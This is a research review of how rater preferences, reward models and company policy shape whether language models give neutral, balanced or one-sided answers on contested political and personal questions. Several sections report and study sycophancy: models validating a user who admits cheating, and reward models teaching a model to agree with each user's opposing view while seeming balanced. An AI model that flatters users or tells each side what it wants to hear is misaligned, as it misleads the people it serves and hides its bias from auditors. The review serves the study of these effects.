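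One user wrote that they did not love their girlfriend and had cheated on her the previous weekend. The neutral model replied with sympathy, told the user their feelings were valid, and did not address the cheating. PlurPO called the cheating a betrayal of trust and said the user had a responsibility to be honest. Earlier research had found that people tend to read neutral replies as approval, so the girlfriend would have good reason to veto the neutral model's reply.

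PlurPO's result does not prove that requiring universal acceptance generally leads to clear answers. In step 3, the frozen copy has only two labels, endorsing and pushing back, and the vetoes depend on the label. Neutral answers have no label, so the simulated people cannot choose one over a verdict. Adding a neutral label might well have changed the outcome, because the user and the other people could all have accepted a neutral answer.

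Cases where people are divided also drop out. If the simulated user vetoes criticism and someone else vetoes endorsement, no answer passes and the prompt produces no training pairs. The training data therefore comes mainly from conflicts in which even the simulated user would accept being told they were wrong. On gun control, for example, a committed supporter and a committed opponent would each veto an answer that took the other's side.

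The trained model can also be too critical. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, it cleared 34.1% of the users whom the forum had blamed, down from 75.0% before training, but it also blamed more of those whom the forum had cleared. A model can easily please both parties to a conflict by telling each that they are in the right, as long as they don't compare answers. When both parties told their own version, the share of cases in which the model cleared both fell from 62.9% to 26.6% after training.

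### Agreement on something specific

People with opposing views agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, concludes that methods that measure only agreement may be naturally biased towards "anodyne" statements. It recommends combining agreement with a measure of how concrete a statement is.

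The bias is strongest when a system chooses from a fixed list of statements in which only the vague ones have support on both sides. A system that writes new statements can sometimes avoid it by finding a specific proposal that nobody had thought of, as the Habermas Machine did with voter turnout. Whether this works depends on the question, because new wording can't resolve a yes-or-no dispute about fines.

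Separating a statement's acceptance from the quality of its content requires two scores. *Agora* (2026), a project that teaches people to find consensus with AI characters, uses a rubric that rates a statement's quality regardless of its popularity. Its example of a popular but poor statement is "the wage should be fair", while a proposal with a clear mechanism may score well despite having little support. But the prompt for its AI grader also gives points for acknowledging uncertainty and unresolved questions. Such a grader would mark down vagueness but could reward other kinds of hedging.

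Automatic measures are even less reliable for this purpose because they can give credit to phrases that take no position. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) uses a dictionary that rates about 40,000 words for how tangible they are, so the word "guns" raises the score of "guns are a difficult subject". It also counts ideas per ten words by adding up the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions. "A fair, balanced and reasonable approach" scores very high on this measure, with four ideas in six words.

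A better test would be to ask people on each side what a statement rules out. Supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws could both accept "gun laws should be sensible", but they would name different laws. They could also both accept that guns at home should be locked away from children, and would then have to agree that leaving a loaded pistol in an open drawer is wrong.

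## Whether people on opposite sides approve of balanced answers

A reward based on raters' approval can favour two-sided answers only if raters approve of them. In May 2026, Stray and colleagues released PARETO, a dataset of 208,152 ratings that 7,434 Americans gave to answers about divisive political issues. On average, the raters liked a two-sided answer almost as much as an argument for their own side, and far more than an argument for the other side. But they were rating answers to other people's questions, and might value balance less in answers to their own.

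### Eight answers to each question

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty, on which Americans disagree about values. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit. Some were neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?") and others were loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?").

Each question had eight answers of about 150 words, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three. It first argued for each side, stating that side's claims as facts. It then condensed the two arguments into the balanced answer, giving each one paragraph of equal length.

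Participants stated their own position on four issues. For each issue, they read one randomly chosen answer without knowing which model had written it, then rated their agreement with seven statements about the answer or the AI. The main results use ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response", converted from a five-point scale to a range from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

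"Conservative" and "liberal" describe a participant's position on each issue, so one person could be conservative on gun control and liberal on taxes. Most participants held a mix of conservative and liberal positions.

The study's standard for answers is maximum equal approval. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The frontier answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides best meets the standard.

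### Approval from each side

The table shows average approval over all 20 issues. The last two columns give the share of issues on which each type of answer reached the frontier and the share on which it came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Best met the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
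| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |

The balanced answer best met the definition on 12 of the 20 issues. Giving each side an equal paragraph did not guarantee this, because one side might have distrusted AI more or thought its own arguments were badly put. Equal approval is not enough to meet the definition either. The two sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but on 19 issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

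On both sides, approval was 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for the side's own argument, and 0.21 higher than for the opposing argument. If the balanced answer lies halfway between the two arguments, these gaps are close to those expected when dislike grows with the square of the distance from a person's own view. Dislike that grows this way favours compromise.

Balanced answers also received high ratings more often than one-sided ones. Stray and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings on all seven statements. The average was at least 0.75 for 42% of balanced answers and 34% of one-sided ones, and 0.25 or less for 4% of balanced answers and 14% of one-sided ones. However, statements such as "This AI response includes my view" naturally favour an answer that includes both views.

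The results for single issues are less certain than the overall averages. Each type of answer had about 186 ratings per issue, or roughly 93 per side if the sides were equal. With so few ratings, one of two similar answers could score higher on an issue by chance.

### How large a majority a one-sided answer needs

Maximum equal approval gives both sides the same weight, however many people are on each, while a reward model trained on mean ratings gives every rater the same weight. A large enough majority can therefore make its own side's argument score highest under the reward model.

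The published averages are enough to estimate how large. If *q* is the share of raters on the conservative side, the conservative argument has a higher mean than the balanced answer when

$$0.74q + 0.48(1-q) > 0.68q + 0.69(1-q)$$

This simplifies to *q* > 0.21 / 0.27, or about 78%. The liberal argument needs the same majority on the liberal side. Stray and colleagues do not report this threshold, which is calculated here from averages over 20 issues. Because those averages are rounded to two decimal places, the true threshold could be from about 74% to 81%.

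In the gun survey by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, about 61% of participants wanted stricter laws. With that split and PARETO's averages, the liberal argument would have a mean rating of 0.64 and the balanced answer 0.69. A reward model trained on mean ratings would score the balanced answer higher, even though most participants agreed with the liberal argument.

A mildly slanted answer can outscore the balanced one with a slightly smaller majority. Liberals rate GPT's default answer 0.03 higher than the balanced answer and conservatives rate it 0.08 lower, so it has the higher mean once liberals make up more than about 73% of raters. A developer who wanted to avoid favouring the slanted answer would have to check how raters split on each issue, because party does not reliably predict a person's position.

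The threshold does not apply to pairwise comparisons. PARETO's participants rated answers one at a time, so the averages don't show how many people would choose the balanced answer over their own side's argument. On guns, the supporters' argument would win 61% of comparisons with the balanced answer if every supporter preferred it, however slightly, and every opponent preferred the balanced answer. In an invented example where only 60% of supporters and 15% of opponents chose the supporters' argument, it would win 42% of comparisons and the balanced answer would win 58%.

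The wording of the rating question matters too. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was on average no more than 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers on the participant's own side. People can apparently recognise that an answer is fair while wishing it agreed with them more. If opponents' fairness ratings changed as much as their approval ratings did, over 90% of raters would have to be on a one-sided answer's side for it to be rated fairer than a balanced one.

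### Where balance costs more

Approval varied widely across the 20 issues. On whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, and on school vouchers, the best answers reached 0.70 with both sides. Winning approval from both sides was harder on abortion and healthcare, though every issue had at least one type of answer that scored above 0.60 with both.

On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer changed from their own side's argument to a balanced one. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. If approval started at the overall averages of 0.74 and 0.75, and opponents react as they do on other issues, a one-sided answer would need a smaller majority to get higher mean approval than a balanced one. The required majority would drop from 78% to about 52% for the argument against abortion, and to about 67% for the argument for moving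 police funds. A reward based on mean approval could therefore favour the argument against legal abortion even if only a narrow majority of raters agreed with it.

Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin".

Among people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 10% complained of false balance, meaning that it treated two positions as equally good when they were not. The figure was 6% for default answers and 7% for one-sided ones. But strong dislike of balanced answers was so rare that the 10% is only about 15 comments, which a language model had sorted by type. More people, 20%, complained that the balanced answer was unclear, compared with 10% for default answers.

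Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided. People with firm opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to give balanced answers lower scores, even though the ratings partly reflect the readers' own opinions.

### Models told to be neutral

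PARETO's balanced answers followed a strict template, whereas in 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall simply told models to be neutral. Their study covered 24 models and 30 political topics. Participants compared pairs of anonymous answers and judged which way they leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards the Democrats.

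When told to be neutral, the models wrote more ambivalent answers and people saw less slant in them, with the largest change among Republicans. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people also thought the neutral answers were higher in quality and trusted them more. These answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". A Google model's answer on the death penalty presented strong arguments from both sides, acknowledged uncertainty, and ended by saying that the states remained divided.

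That answer covers both sides and also expresses doubt, so the experiment can't show which kind of hedging people liked. Its result differs from the tests on factual questions, where raters and reward models marked down expressions of doubt. This difference fits the idea that doubt lowers an answer's rating less when the question is about values.

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the survey, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers judged unslanted as much higher in quality than answers judged to favour either party, including their own. Hall takes this as evidence that Americans do not want an AI that echoes their politics.

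The finding could be partly circular. Someone who agrees with an answer may see it as common sense and so judge it both unslanted and good. PARETO avoids this problem because the researchers decided in advance which answers were balanced. In that study, people rated their own side's argument slightly higher. Together, the two studies suggest that most people value balance but still slightly prefer agreement when an answer openly argues for their side.

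Both studies deal with questions of value, where neither side can be shown to be wrong, so approval of two-sided answers about gun control does not justify rewarding them on every subject. Hall gives an example where such an answer was a mistake. In February 2024, somebody asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed the fault.

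### When the rater is also the user

The main objection to these results is that raters in training data often judge answers to their own questions. Participants do this in PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations, and so do visitors who vote on answers in Chatbot Arena. These questions may reveal what the raters think, and the reward model's input includes the question as well as the answer.

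Suppose a gun owner asks, "Why do politicians want to disarm honest people?" and a supporter of stricter laws asks, "Why won't politicians stand up to the gun lobby?" Each then rates the replies. Each question comes almost entirely from one side of the issue, so almost 100% of its raters share the user's view, well above the 78% at which a one-sided answer has the higher mean score. On PARETO's averages, an answer that agrees with the user would score about 0.75 and a balanced one about 0.69. Training on these ratings could teach the language model to agree with both people.

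Recruiting equal numbers of gun owners and their opponents would not help, because which group is asking can be inferred from the question. It would help with a question that doesn't indicate the group, such as "Should gun laws be stricter?", because the two groups' ratings would be pooled and the balanced answer would again have the higher mean.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formal account of this tendency to agree with the user. It compares answers that endorse the view in the prompt with answers that correct it. For each pair, it takes the probability *P* that raters choose the agreeing answer, converts it to log-odds, and averages over pairs:

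$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

*B* is 0.41 if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, and −0.41 if they choose it 40% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when *B* is above zero. *B* can be positive for opposite opinions on the same topic, so a reward model trained on a dataset that covers both sides can still favour agreement with each.

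The paper also tests public reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement with the user more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

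Raters could favour answers that agree with the user because they share the user's opinion, or because they find agreement more supportive even when they don't share it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the first reason makes this bias strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, and that using separate raters would weaken it. The paper's experiments don't test this. If the second reason matters more, separate raters would help less, because they too could reward a reply for being kind to the user.

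People do prefer replies that side with them in personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a personal conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice.

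The effect on quality was 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts, and 0.46 points in the real ones. If people especially liked agreement with their own views, the real conflicts should have shown the largest effect. But the third experiment also used a longer conversation instead of a single reply, which could explain the difference.

These experiments compare endorsement with criticism in personal conflicts. PARETO shows why that comparison is a poor guide to how people rate balanced answers. Its participants strongly preferred agreement to opposition, yet they approved of the balanced answer nearly as much as agreement. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral reply in their experiments, but they did find that people often took neutral replies as approval. In personal advice, a noncommittal reply might therefore earn some of the reward for agreement.

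Raters also seem to like some kinds of softness in advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of measures for social sycophancy, compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, two-thirds of them from PRISM. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. The comparison gives no sign that raters penalised indirect language, though it doesn't show that such language caused them to prefer an answer.

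A preference for agreement can therefore work against two-sided answers on politics while favouring gentle wording in advice. Researchers can also miss this preference if they look only at averages. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that a model can represent a range of opinions across its users while agreeing with each of them. If it told gun owners that gun laws were too strict and their opponents that the laws were too lax, its average position could be central even though nobody had received a balanced answer.

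Asking users whether an answer was neutral might not reveal this either. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the chatbot that endorsed them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". To detect it, an auditor would have to ask a model the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and compare the replies.

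## How often deployed models take the middle position, and why

Some released models write neutral text on most contested questions, while others usually take a side. How often a model stays neutral also depends on the task and on which answers the test allows. Example answers, raters' judgements and company rules all shape these models, so a high rate of neutral answers is not enough by itself to identify the cause.

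### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* tested six models in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, such as introducing an aviation tax, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and opinion pieces. Each model answered every combination once, in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the texts on the five-point scale from *IssueBench*, with a separate label for refusals.

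The table covers the prompts that did not describe the proposal as a good or bad idea. It shows the number of proposals for which at least half of a model's texts received the same label.

| Model | Mostly in favour | Mostly neutral or ambivalent | No majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
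| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

Given neutral prompts, no model mostly opposed or mostly refused any proposal. The wording of the prompts may explain the lack of opposition. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already favours one side. Grok may therefore have been following the request when it wrote supportive texts, and GPT may have been departing from it when it wrote balanced ones. When the prompt explicitly called a proposal a good idea, GPT supported it 83% of the time and Grok 93%. When the prompt called it a bad idea, every model argued against it at least 97% of the time.

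The neutral label covers both midpoint and two-sided answers, so the count of 77 does not show which kind GPT wrote. The researchers had not yet finished checking the labels against those of human coders.

Average positions are even harder to interpret. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 neutral, and refused three times. Of these texts, 31 argued for one side without mentioning the other, but the average position was −0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, which looks like mild opposition.

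### Forced choices and neutral options

*MillStone* describes two opposing positions on an issue and tells the model to pick A or B, which leaves no room for a balanced essay. Five models answered questions on 107 issues from Britannica's ProCon website, and four others answered questions on ten of those issues. Each question had six wordings, and each model saw every wording 15 times.

Claude Opus 4 declined to choose in 83% of its answers on gun control, 74% on reparations for slavery and 38% on abortion. It declined more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. The other models declined 0.2% of the time on average. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so later models may behave differently.

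Opus 4 stopped refusing when the researchers added arguments to the prompt, even when both sides had the same number of arguments. Perhaps the prompt then read as a request to judge the arguments rather than to give the model's own opinion, but *MillStone* does not test this.

A forced choice hides neutrality because a model without a preference still has to pick an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku split its answers evenly on whether to take down historic statues. An even split could mean that the model had no preference, or that its answers shifted with small changes in wording, but neither would make its individual answers moderate.

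In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much forced choices hide neutrality by asking 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They first allowed only two answers, then added "Equal Preference" and "Depends". With the added options, models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

Those rates are weak evidence about politics, because whether truthfulness matters more than privacy does depend on the situation, and offering "Depends" as an option encourages that answer. Still, the models seem to have given neutral answers where their preferences were weak. Mahajan and colleagues also ranked 16 values by the models' forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.2 with the one from forced abstract comparisons. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when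 the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally and the researchers ranked the values using only its non-neutral answers.

When the dilemmas offered neutral options too, the correlation fell to near or below zero for many models, because they made too few firm choices to produce a reliable ranking. Most Llama models still picked a side in the dilemmas, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models almost never did.

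Role-play has the opposite effect. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 political scenarios, such as a dispute over the minimum wage. Three models, including two of the eight tested, scored the replies for commitment from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance with a commitment to act). The average was 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 during the role-play. It peaked at 4.75 when models were given a deadline and asked what was non-negotiable. That prompt practically requires a firm position, so the result shows that models can commit when a task calls for it, but not that they were concealing an opinion earlier.

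### The same model before and after training

Comparing a finished model with its base model, which has only learned to continue text, shows what later training changed. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, made this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They asked both models 434 short questions on controversial topics, five times each, and had GPT-4 label every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and its five answers to the same question agreed with each other more often than the base model's did.

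The chat version's answers were also about eleven times as long, which left far more room for a second viewpoint. Lake and colleagues got very similar answers from the base model by adding examples and content hints to its prompt. Training may therefore have selected a way of answering that the base model could already produce.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in newer models. They showed posts by politicians to the base and finished versions of three models and asked each version whether it supported the post, opposed it, was neutral or was not sure.

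| Model | Neutral answers, base version | Neutral answers, finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may have encouraged neutrality on purpose. Part of the increase could also come from the finished models understanding multiple-choice instructions better.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of raters, because developers usually train a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before training it on preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the two stages separately in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

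Most of the neutrality came from the example answers. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the answers on these topics are neutral. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples in which 67% of the relevant answers are supportive, raised that probability by only 1 point. A model can therefore become neutral by imitating another company's model, whatever made that model neutral.

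Preference training then made the models slightly less neutral. The table shows how much the probability of a neutral answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning method for RLHF, and SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
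| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The UltraFeedback result is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that preference training pushes models to the middle, but a language model scored the answers in that dataset, not people. With HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons, the models' positions stayed largely stable. Bhatia and colleagues found that in both datasets the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed more in style and length. Raters cannot teach a model to favour neutral answers if they rarely compare them with partisan ones.

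Preference training can change a model's positions when the answers in each pair take different positions. Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 53 points in a small Llama model. None of the pairs was designed to favour a neutral answer.

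Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a neutral baseline on pairs of answers in which the neutral one was preferred. After training, 45% of its answers to requests for general advice were neutral, as were 96% of its answers to statements of harmful intent. The labels came from a language model, not people, so a model can become strongly neutral without a rater distribution that favours neutrality.

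A model's average position may also come from the text it first learned from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions of models, including several stages of the open model OLMo 3, with those in their training documents. Across eight policy areas, the average correlation between the two was 0.88. OLMo 3's base version already leaned in the same directions as later versions, and further training mainly changed how strongly it leaned.

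On law and order, most of the datasets and most of the models had no clear lean. The score is an average in which opposing answers cancel out, so the lack of a lean does not show that a model took a middle position. The correlation also does not prove that the documents caused the models' positions.

### Neutrality as company policy

Companies also train models directly to be neutral. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that since early 2024 the company has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that match written character traits. One trait is discussing perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Another is answering so that nobody can identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Because this reward depends on how well an answer fits the traits, it could favour a neutral answer even if most raters preferred a partisan one.

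That policy fits Claude Opus 4's refusals in *MillStone*. *MillStone* also suggests that deliberate training caused them. Anthropic includes similar rules in the instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own website, but these are a less likely explanation because the *MillStone* researchers used a cloud service for developers. The policy doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely refused, or why Opus 4 refused more than twice as often on gun control as on abortion, although the same trait in the policy names both topics.

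OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political perspectives. A model marks answers down if they present political opinions as the chatbot's own, cover the sides unequally, dismiss or amplify the user's view, or refuse without a valid reason. Unless the user asks for one side, the answer least likely to be marked down sets out several positions and endorses none.

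OpenAI based this test on its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. An earlier update, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, endorses "intellectual freedom" to explore and debate difficult ideas, which discourages refusals. GPT's results in Sweden fit both aims, since most of its text was neutral and it refused only 0.2% of requests. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Swedish researchers had collected the answers by mid-August, so their results reflect earlier rules.

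A model can be even-handed without taking a middle position. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether both replies were equally helpful, so two equally forceful essays for opposite sides could pass. Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and GPT-5 89%. Measured separately, Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% of its answers, more often than GPT-5. In Sweden, a later GPT model was neutral far more often than a later Grok. These two results don't show that OpenAI or xAI changed its approach, because the tasks differed and Anthropic tested Grok with its usual instructions but GPT-5 without any.

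Governments also add pressure. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models bought by US agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but companies may prefer not to maintain a separate version for the public. It cannot have caused Claude Opus 4's refusals, because Anthropic had released that model two months earlier.

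### Why observation cannot settle the cause

Rater-based rewards could produce much of the same behaviour, since people on both sides tend to approve of balanced answers. A reward model that leans towards one group could instead move a language model's answers away from the centre. Raters and policy are not fully separate causes, because a company can put its policy into the instructions that raters follow. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* adds that a classifier may block a political question before the model receives it, or a filter may change the answer afterwards. A researcher who sees only the final reply cannot tell which of these causes shaped it.

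To test whether ratings affect how often models take the middle position, developers could train copies of one model on the same example answers, with the same instructions and pairs of neutral and partisan replies, and change only whose ratings they used or how they combined them. If the copies then differed in how often they took the middle position, the ratings would be the cause. None of these studies of released models makes that comparison.
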